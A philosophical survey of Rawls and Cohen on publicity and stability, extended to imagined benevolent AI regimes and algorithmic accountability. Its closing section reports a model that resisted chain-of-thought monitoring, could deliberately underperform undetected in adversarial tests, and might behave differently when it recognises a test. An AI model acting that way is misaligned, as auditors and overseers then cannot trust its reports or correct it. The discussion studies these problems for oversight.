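Estlund adds that the parties are not choosing rules for any actual society, because they assume everyone will comply. A government that copied their principles into law without allowing for crime and tax evasion might get poor results. He still thinks Cohen has a point, since even parties who assume full compliance reason about what would work well. But he and Williams are right that Rawls's principles are for assessing a society's rules, and so cannot simply be some of those rules.

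Williams also argued that Rawls never aimed at fundamental principles in Cohen's sense. Rawls defined principles of justice by their role, which is to assign rights and duties and settle how people should share the benefits of cooperation. He also said that, other things being equal, we should prefer the conception of justice whose wider consequences are better. On this interpretation, step 1 of the argument is false, and Rawls and Cohen were partly answering different questions. Rawls could even accept that a world where some people are blind and others can see is in one sense not fully just, even if nobody could detect or prevent the difference, while saying that he used the word differently.

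The dispute affects what people owe one another, so it is more than verbal. Suppose that Cohen's pure principle ranks the society with incomes of 400, 450 and 500 above the society with 200, 400 and 800. Williams can grant this and still deny that talented workers have even a defeasible duty to choose their jobs accordingly, given how little anyone can verify. Cohen thought that workers who hold out for 800 are failing to act justly. Williams and Cohen would therefore disagree about whether a surgeon does anything wrong by taking the higher salary, even if they agreed on how to use the word "justice".

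### Does Cohen's distinction undermine his ethos?

Cohen first argued that Rawls cannot consistently apply the difference principle to institutions while exempting people's choices at work. He later argued that the difference principle is only a rule of regulation. Johannsen argues in *Cohen on Rawls* that these criticisms conflict.

If justice is a basic value, it bears on personal choices as well as on laws, because a basic value counts wherever applying it makes sense. People design rules of regulation, by contrast, for particular circumstances, and a rule that works well for a tax authority may work badly for someone choosing a career. So if the difference principle is a rule of regulation, Rawls can apply it to institutions alone without contradicting himself.

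Johannsen, in *Cohen’s Equivocal Attack on Rawls’s Basic Structure Restriction*, develops the point by considering Cohen's reply to the charge that his ethos is too demanding. Cohen granted people a prerogative to pursue their own interests. He also counted their happiness as well as their income, so talented workers could not have a duty to make themselves more miserable than everyone else. This makes it harder to tell what the ethos requires, as Williams had complained. Johannsen thinks that in such replies Cohen treats the difference principle as a value to weigh against others, although he officially regarded it as a rule that already takes the other values into account.

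Moving publicity out of justice does not protect Cohen's ethos from Williams's objection. On Cohen's own distinction, a good rule of regulation needs publicity, and an ethos for choosing jobs and negotiating salaries has to guide people's conduct. If people cannot work out what it requires, it fails as a rule, whether or not publicity is part of justice.

Johannsen adds that an unclear rule distributes burdens unequally, because some people will do more than it requires and others less through honest mistakes. On Cohen's account, inequalities that nobody chose are unjust, so a follower of Cohen has a reason of justice to prefer clear rules, though only an instrumental one. Johannsen suggests starting from the public standard that Peter Singer proposed for giving to the global poor, which clearly specifies how much to give and does not require unlimited sacrifice.

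Cohen's best response may be to give up the charge of inconsistency. He could say that workers who hold out for 800 fall short of justice as a value, even if no good rule forbids what they do. That would preserve his moral criticism of them. But a worker could not determine from that value what salary she may accept, and Cohen's claim about the ethos was supposed to help her do so.

### Four positions on publicity

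Cohen asked whether publicity helps determine what is just, which is not the question that divides the intrinsic and instrumental readings. Someone may think that secrecy wrongs people in itself but that the wrong is not an injustice. She may also think that publicity matters only for its effects and that these effects help determine which principles are principles of justice. There are therefore four possible positions:

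| Why publicity matters | Does it help determine what is just? | Who holds this view or comes close |
|---|---|---|
| For its own sake | Yes | Rawls, when he argues from coercion and the formation of character; Lister, about reasonable assurance |
| For its own sake | No | Brink, about moral theories in general; Cohen could also accept it |
| For its effects | Yes | Rawls, when he favours simple principles because people will comply with them |
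| For its effects | No | De Lazari-Radek and Singer, about morality in general; Cohen, if he valued publicity only as a means |

Andrew Lister's 2020 account of reciprocity gives the most direct reason to reject step 5. If social justice itself requires reasonable assurance that others would share, some of what Williams wanted from publicity belongs to justice. Cohen could answer that Lister has described a valuable kind of community, which is a different value from justice.

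That answer would be open to doubt because, as Johannsen notes, Cohen was unsure in *Why Not Socialism?* (2009) whether community belongs to justice. If it does, and if the right kind of community requires citizens to share knowledge of their principles, then publicity belongs to justice too.

Cohen's row in the table is also uncertain. He said that societies adopt rules of regulation for their effects, which suggests that he valued publicity as a means. But he thought societies should judge those effects by their basic values, and openness might be one of them. If it is, his argument allows a society to adopt a public rule partly because having it is a way of being open with people, and not only for what openness leads to.

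Suppose the housing committee's secret points scale puts every member in the same flat as a public scale would and has no bad effects. If publicity matters only for its effects and lies outside justice, nobody has a complaint. If publicity matters for its own sake and belongs to justice, the committee has treated its members unjustly, even though each of them has the right flat.

Someone who builds publicity into justice because of its effects may also call the secret scale unjust, even though it does no harm. She would be reasoning like a motorist who thinks it wrong to run a red light on an empty road because the rule does good in general. A critic can ask why the general benefits should matter in a case where they are absent, as act-consequentialists ask about Hooker's rules.

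If publicity matters for its own sake but is not part of justice, the members can still demand to see the scale. They cannot appeal to Rawls's principle that people must reform unjust institutions, however efficient. The committee could reply that secrecy prevents a hundred quarrels a year, and the members would have to argue that openness is worth the quarrels.

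## Whether a benevolent AI regime could fail the tests, 2016 to 2026

In a benevolent AI regime, AI systems or a few people who control them rule with good results for their subjects. The case is useful here because the usual instrumental objections to secret government, that it makes mistakes and abuses its power, might not apply. Several philosophers have applied Rawls's theory to AI, but none seems to have asked whether such a regime could meet both the publicity and the stability condition, so we have to infer the answers from the theories themselves.

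In *Participation, prediction, and publicity*, Bay (2023) rejects Ashrafian's proposal to let an AI agent carry out the deliberation that produces a Rawlsian social contract for humans. Bay argues that the proposal contradicts the foundations of Rawls's theory. But the terms such an agent chose might still be fair, and we could still ask what people living under them need to know.

Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI increasingly shapes how the basic structure of society works, and that AI systems with this role must therefore meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes. This extends Rawls's theory to a new kind of institution, so the uncertainty about why publicity binds applies there too. If openness matters only for its effects when officials govern, the same is presumably true when AI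 systems govern.

### Respect and results in the case for explanation

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher warned about "algocracy", a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit what people can do. He worried less about hidden algorithms than about ones nobody could understand even if they saw them. He compared the danger to an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher argued that decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both.

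The argument depends on how much people need to comprehend. Suppose an algorithm selects taxpayers for investigation. Danaher argued that respect for their moral equality requires that they be able to examine the factors it uses, and that knowing it picks the most likely tax evaders is not enough. But he held a mixed view of legitimacy, on which good enough results could outweigh the loss of comprehension. He thought algorithms might collect more tax than officials do, and perhaps discriminate less, so he did not recommend dismantling them.

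*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. Because algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, the paper questions whether standards designed for human government apply to them. This is a problem for the view that publicity binds for its own sake, because a claim to publicity has to be a claim against someone. But the people who design and install these systems do have obligations. The problem is most serious for a regime that nobody controls any longer, though its subjects may still have a complaint against whoever gave up control.

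Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, started from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what an algorithm's output is evidence of and whether it is fair to act on it. A bank's system might refuse loans to people who apply at night because such applicants default more often. Some people would accept a reliable correlation as a good enough reason, while others would want the bank to judge applicants by their own conduct. Telling applicants the rule does not settle this disagreement, so Binns turned to Rawls's idea of public reason. His case rests mainly on respect, because he seeks rules that treat people as equals even though they disagree.

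The case for explanation can also start from what people need to look after themselves. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model to evaluate its schoolteachers, and teachers fired because of their scores could find nobody to explain the scores to them. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes influencing rules, planning their lives around them and contesting mistakes. The argument sounds instrumental because explanations protect this interest, but Vredenburgh also asks whether each person could reasonably reject an arrangement, so benefits to others do not simply cancel one person's complaint.

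Part of this argument no longer applies in a benevolent regime if the system makes no mistakes, because there are none to contest. But a builder deciding whether to retrain as a nurse still wants to know what the rules reward, even if the system would leave her equally well off either way.

Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy. The problem of publicity in public authority*, deny that efficiency and accuracy are enough to make a public authority's use of machine learning legitimate. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the fullest reasons for such a view. He holds that any reasonably competent member of a community should be able to determine that whoever governs it does so by proper procedures and with the right to govern. Two of his examples support this:

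- **The litter constables.** A town uses a secret random process to appoint 100 constables and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up some litter, but he cannot show that he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority over you.
- **The horoscope.** A man bases every decision on his horoscope and, by luck, everything goes well. Lazar thinks he is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

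The second example applies the fixed-results test to a single life. Lazar thinks a community loses self-determination in the same way when it relies on decisions it cannot understand. But the man with the horoscope succeeds by luck, whereas people under a reliable AI system might have good grounds to trust it and may be more like patients who take a competent doctor's advice.

Lazar allows that patients can reasonably prefer an unexplained treatment that works better, because trials can measure how well it works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors want what their patients want. He thinks these conditions are often missing when institutions use AI to govern, but a benevolent regime might satisfy all of them. Lazar would still object to it, since he thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. But that objection is about who holds power,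 so it applies equally to a dictator who explains everything. He also argues, on instrumental grounds, that illegitimate rulers are unlikely to use power wisely for long.

Writers on AI have said less about stability. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) warns that when people do not accept an authority, their compliance is fragile and depends on constant surveillance and the threat of force. This argument appeals to effects, and AI may weaken it. Lazar notes that AI turns camera networks into very comprehensive surveillance tools. A regime that could watch everyone cheaply would need its subjects' loyalty less.

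*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) includes publicity and stability among the visible features of lawful rule, though "stability" here seems to mean that the rules do not keep changing. It treats public resistance as a sign that a government lacks authorisation or that its reasons are opaque. This approach is sensible for most governments, but it would not detect either problem in a government that shaped opinion well enough to prevent any resistance.

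### Five regimes with the same results

Imagine five islands, each governed by an AI system that sets taxes, pay and medical priorities. All five systems follow the principle that inequalities must benefit the worst off. Everyone on one island has a counterpart on each of the others with the same income, security, health and happiness. Security includes protection from the system's future mistakes. On each island, a builder called Mara earns 30,000 a year and waits eight weeks for a knee operation.

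- **The secret regime** never reveals its principle. Mara receives a date for her operation and no reason for it.
- **The unverifiable regime** publishes the principle and follows it, but nobody can check whether Mara's eight weeks follow from it.
- **The pretext regime** lets anyone check that it follows the principle. Its official justification is that the worst off have the strongest claims. In fact the designers chose the principle because it keeps people quiet, and the system would drop it if that ever changed.
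- **The moulding regime** discloses its principle, calculations and reasons. It also selects each person's lessons, news and entertainment to make her approve of the principle. It discloses this too, along with evidence that the same methods would have won approval for almost any principle.
- **The open regime** discloses everything and leaves people to form their views through ordinary schooling and argument.

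None of the five islands lets its people vote or replace the system. Rawls would condemn them all for this, because his first principle protects political liberties. We have to set that objection aside to isolate publicity and stability, so even the open regime counts as faultless only apart from its denial of political liberties.

The secret regime violates the publicity condition. The unverifiable regime may satisfy it if people have other good reasons to believe that the system follows its principle, but it fails the stricter test for public rules. The pretext regime falls short of full publicity because citizens cannot find the real justification. The moulding regime discloses everything, but it lacks stability for the right reasons because its techniques would have produced support for almost any principle.

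The table gives the verdicts each theory seems to imply. The rule consequentialist applies Hooker's test to a code for governments. The Kantian thinks, like Rawls in 1980, that people must be able to understand and accept the terms on which institutions coerce and shape them. Kant's own publicity test would be easier to pass, because a system that nobody can resist could safely announce its principle.

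| Regime | Act consequentialist | Rule consequentialist | Kantian | Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | No fault (disputed) | Breaks a good rule (disputed) | Wrongs its subjects | Just, though it may lack another value |
| Unverifiable | No fault | Breaks a good rule if checking is cheap (disputed) | Wrongs them if they have no other grounds for trust (disputed) | Just, though it may lack another value |
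| Pretext | No fault | Breaks a good rule | Wrongs its subjects (disputed) | Just, though it may lack another value |
| Moulding | No fault | Breaks a good rule if such methods invite abuse (disputed) | Wrongs its subjects (disputed) | Just in its distribution (disputed) |
| Open | No fault | No fault | No fault | No fault |

### The consequentialists' verdicts

An act consequentialist who counts only income, security, health and happiness as goods finds no fault in the secret regime. One who also counts public knowledge or the satisfaction of people's desires might prefer the open regime.

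The rule consequentialist objects to the secret regime because governments that keep their principles secret often govern badly. The AI system is like Hooker's genius, who must follow the simple rules that suit everybody. The verdict could change if reliably benevolent AI systems had a separate code, since secrecy would do no harm if only they practised it. A rule consequentialist could reply that people have no safe way to tell which systems qualify. That is a good reply, but it depends entirely on the risk of mistakes. On an island where secrecy makes mistakes no more likely than openness would, she condemns the regime only because of what happens elsewhere.

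Her verdict on the unverifiable regime depends on whether requiring a system that people can check would worsen results. In this example the open regime achieves the same results, so a good rule would require checking. But if a thousand more patients would die each year under the only systems that people can check, the best rule might permit an unverifiable system for medicine while still forbidding one for criminal trials.

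A rule consequentialist also cannot object to the moulding regime just because it shapes what people believe. Her own code needs parents and schools to teach it, and it works better the more firmly people accept it. She would have to argue that governments with the power to tailor persuasion to each person generally abuse it. They probably do, but this argument treats the lack of reasoned support as a warning sign rather than as wrong in itself.

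### The Kantian's verdicts and Cohen's

Kantians disagree about the unverifiable regime. Cohen's egalitarian ethos is also hard to verify, but nobody enforces it by law. The system, however, takes Mara's taxes and decides how long she waits in pain. If she cannot tell whether these decisions follow the published principle, accepting the principle does not mean she accepts how the system treats her.

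But Rawls required only that citizens know or reasonably believe that their institutions satisfy the principles, and a long record of good results might support such a belief. Lazar seems to ask for more. He argues that people who cannot tell whether a government treats them as equals do not have equal standing, because social relations consist partly in how people understand them. This seems too strong for single decisions, since an anonymous examiner can treat candidates as equals even though no candidate can check her own mark. Lazar does not require an explanation of every decision, as long as the community can find out how the system makes decisions in general. The Kantian should probably condemn the unverifiable regime only if its people have no good evidence about how it works.

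The pretext regime's official justification may be good, and Mara can accept the principle on that basis. A follower of Rawls might say that she therefore has a justification available and that the system hides only its designers' motive. Lazar would disagree, because he thinks that rulers owe the community explanations, which show how and why someone made a decision. He distinguishes these from justifications, which show that the decision was permissible.

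The example supports Lazar. Mara believes the principle protects her because she has a strong claim, but it protects her only as long as people like her might cause trouble. She can't know this from the official justification, so she doesn't know how secure her terms are, even if the system never changes them.

Such a pretext can also arise without a lie. Computer scientists sometimes explain a complex model by building a simpler one that gives similar outputs. Vredenburgh thinks these approximate rules are often good enough, but considers the worry that they can give people an illusion of understanding. The simple model might show waiting times depending on medical need, while the complex model relies on something correlated with need. The designers could then sincerely publish the wrong reason. A Kantian could not accuse them of manipulation, but Mara would still not know the real reason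 for her eight weeks.

The moulding regime is the hardest case. Every society shapes its children, and Rawls gave publicity an educational role. A defender of the regime could add that it deceives nobody and that Mara can look up exactly how it influenced her. That seems to satisfy Rawls's requirement that free persons be able to examine how their institutions influence them.

But Mara can benefit from this information only if she can still judge it for herself, and the system has shaped her judgement too. Because its methods would have won support for almost any principle, we can't infer from her support whether she would accept this one on reflection. In the open regime, people have at least some chance of rejecting bad arguments. The difference is one of degree, since ordinary schools also teach children to approve of their country, and no Kantian has an exact rule for how much influence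 is too much. But a regime that could make people approve of almost any principle is well past any plausible limit.

The case also separates two reasons for wanting reasoned support. Rawls hoped that citizens who reason together in public would assure one another that they will act justly. *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem* questions whether this can work, because public reason leaves many questions open and people can argue for whatever answer favours their private interests. The moulding regime avoids this problem because it can make everyone just and confident that the others are too. If reasoned support mattered only as a source of assurance, the moulding regime would be better than the open one.

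Cohen's verdicts are simpler because all five islands have the same distribution. If it is just on one, it is just on all, and any complaint about openness appeals to a value other than justice. The moulding regime complicates this because Cohen also cared about the choices people make at work. Suppose its surgeons accept modest pay because the system has taught them an egalitarian ethos. Cohen's account of justice gives no obvious reason to ask how they acquired it. But he might have doubted that they act justly if the same system could as easily have made them hold out for higher pay. He did not discuss such a case, and his separation of justice from stability does not settle it.

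### Auditors in place of citizens

Hardly anyone could follow the calculations of an advanced AI system, even if its operators published them all. It may therefore seem better to have experts check the system on everyone's behalf, as inspectors do with aircraft. Similarly, de Laat (2018) concludes in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* that full transparency for oversight bodies alone is the only feasible option, at least for now, and that extending it to the public is normally inadvisable.

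On the instrumental reading, audits could replace publicity completely if auditors caught errors and abuses as reliably as an informed public would. Vredenburgh gives a reason to doubt that they would. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know what to make of such a score. Vredenburgh concludes that evidence of unfairness, which is what audits produce, is often useless to people unless someone also explains why a decision-maker thought the score relevant.

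If honest, competent and independent auditors tested the unverifiable regime's system and reported that it follows its principle, Mara would have good reason to believe them, and Rawls asked only for reasonable belief. But the auditors could not repair the secret regime by certifying that its hidden principle is good, because Mara still could not consider the principle and decide whether to accept it.

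In the pretext regime, the auditors would have to publish the designers' real reason, which would end the pretext. In the moulding regime, they would find nothing hidden, and they could not supply reasoned support on other people's behalf. Auditors can therefore do the checking, but people still have to know the principles and judge them for themselves.

Even checking the system raises a problem of trust. Danaher argues that human review would tend to replace rule by algorithms with "epistocracy", or rule by those with superior knowledge. Ordinary citizens and the courts would depend on experts to tell them what the system does. He admits that people already depend on experts in many public decisions, but he thinks this is a compromise that we should improve on if we can. *Beyond transparency* similarly argues that two common ways of explaining algorithms, publishing how they work and telling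 a person what would have changed the decision, both leave people in problematic relationships of dependence.

Whom the experts answer to may determine how bad this dependence is. Lazar accepts that an army can explain its use of AI to democratic representatives in a secure setting and keep it from the general public. The islands have no such representatives, so auditors who reported only to the system's controllers would only increase the number of people who know the secret. Vredenburgh proposes free experts who would help individuals directly, as a caseworker helps someone through the welfare system. These experts would see many cases, so they could also notice patterns that no single person could. An island might go further by choosing some of its auditors by lot and training them, which would give Mara the same chance of serving as everyone else, though she probably never would.

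AI systems could do some of this work. Vredenburgh would allow AI experts for lower-stakes decisions, and Danaher considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to interpret the systems that govern them. He points out that most people would have to rely on others to design the assistant. He also cites human-computer chess teams, in which strong players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. If Mara must defer to her assistant in the same way, she will still depend on an authority she doesn't understand.

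Auditors must also be able to see what the system is doing. Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor these for signs of bad behaviour. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, although better aligned, and that in adversarial tests it could deliberately underperform without detection. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by the model's use of a design called looped Transformers. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until humans could not follow their models' reasoning at all.

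This affects some audits more than others. Lazar thinks people need to know which rules, evidence and decision-makers lie behind a decision, and can learn this without a technical account of the model. For instance, an auditor could change one fact in Mara's file and see whether her waiting time changes. Such tests might be enough for the unverifiable regime. To expose the pretext regime, an auditor would need to know why the system follows its principle, which is hard to learn from its decisions alone.

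If a system can recognise a test and behave differently during it, even the experiment with Mara's file becomes unreliable. OpenAI's findings came largely from evaluations in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of what it usually does. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Without them, the auditors of a sufficiently capable system might, like Mara, have to take its reasons on trust.
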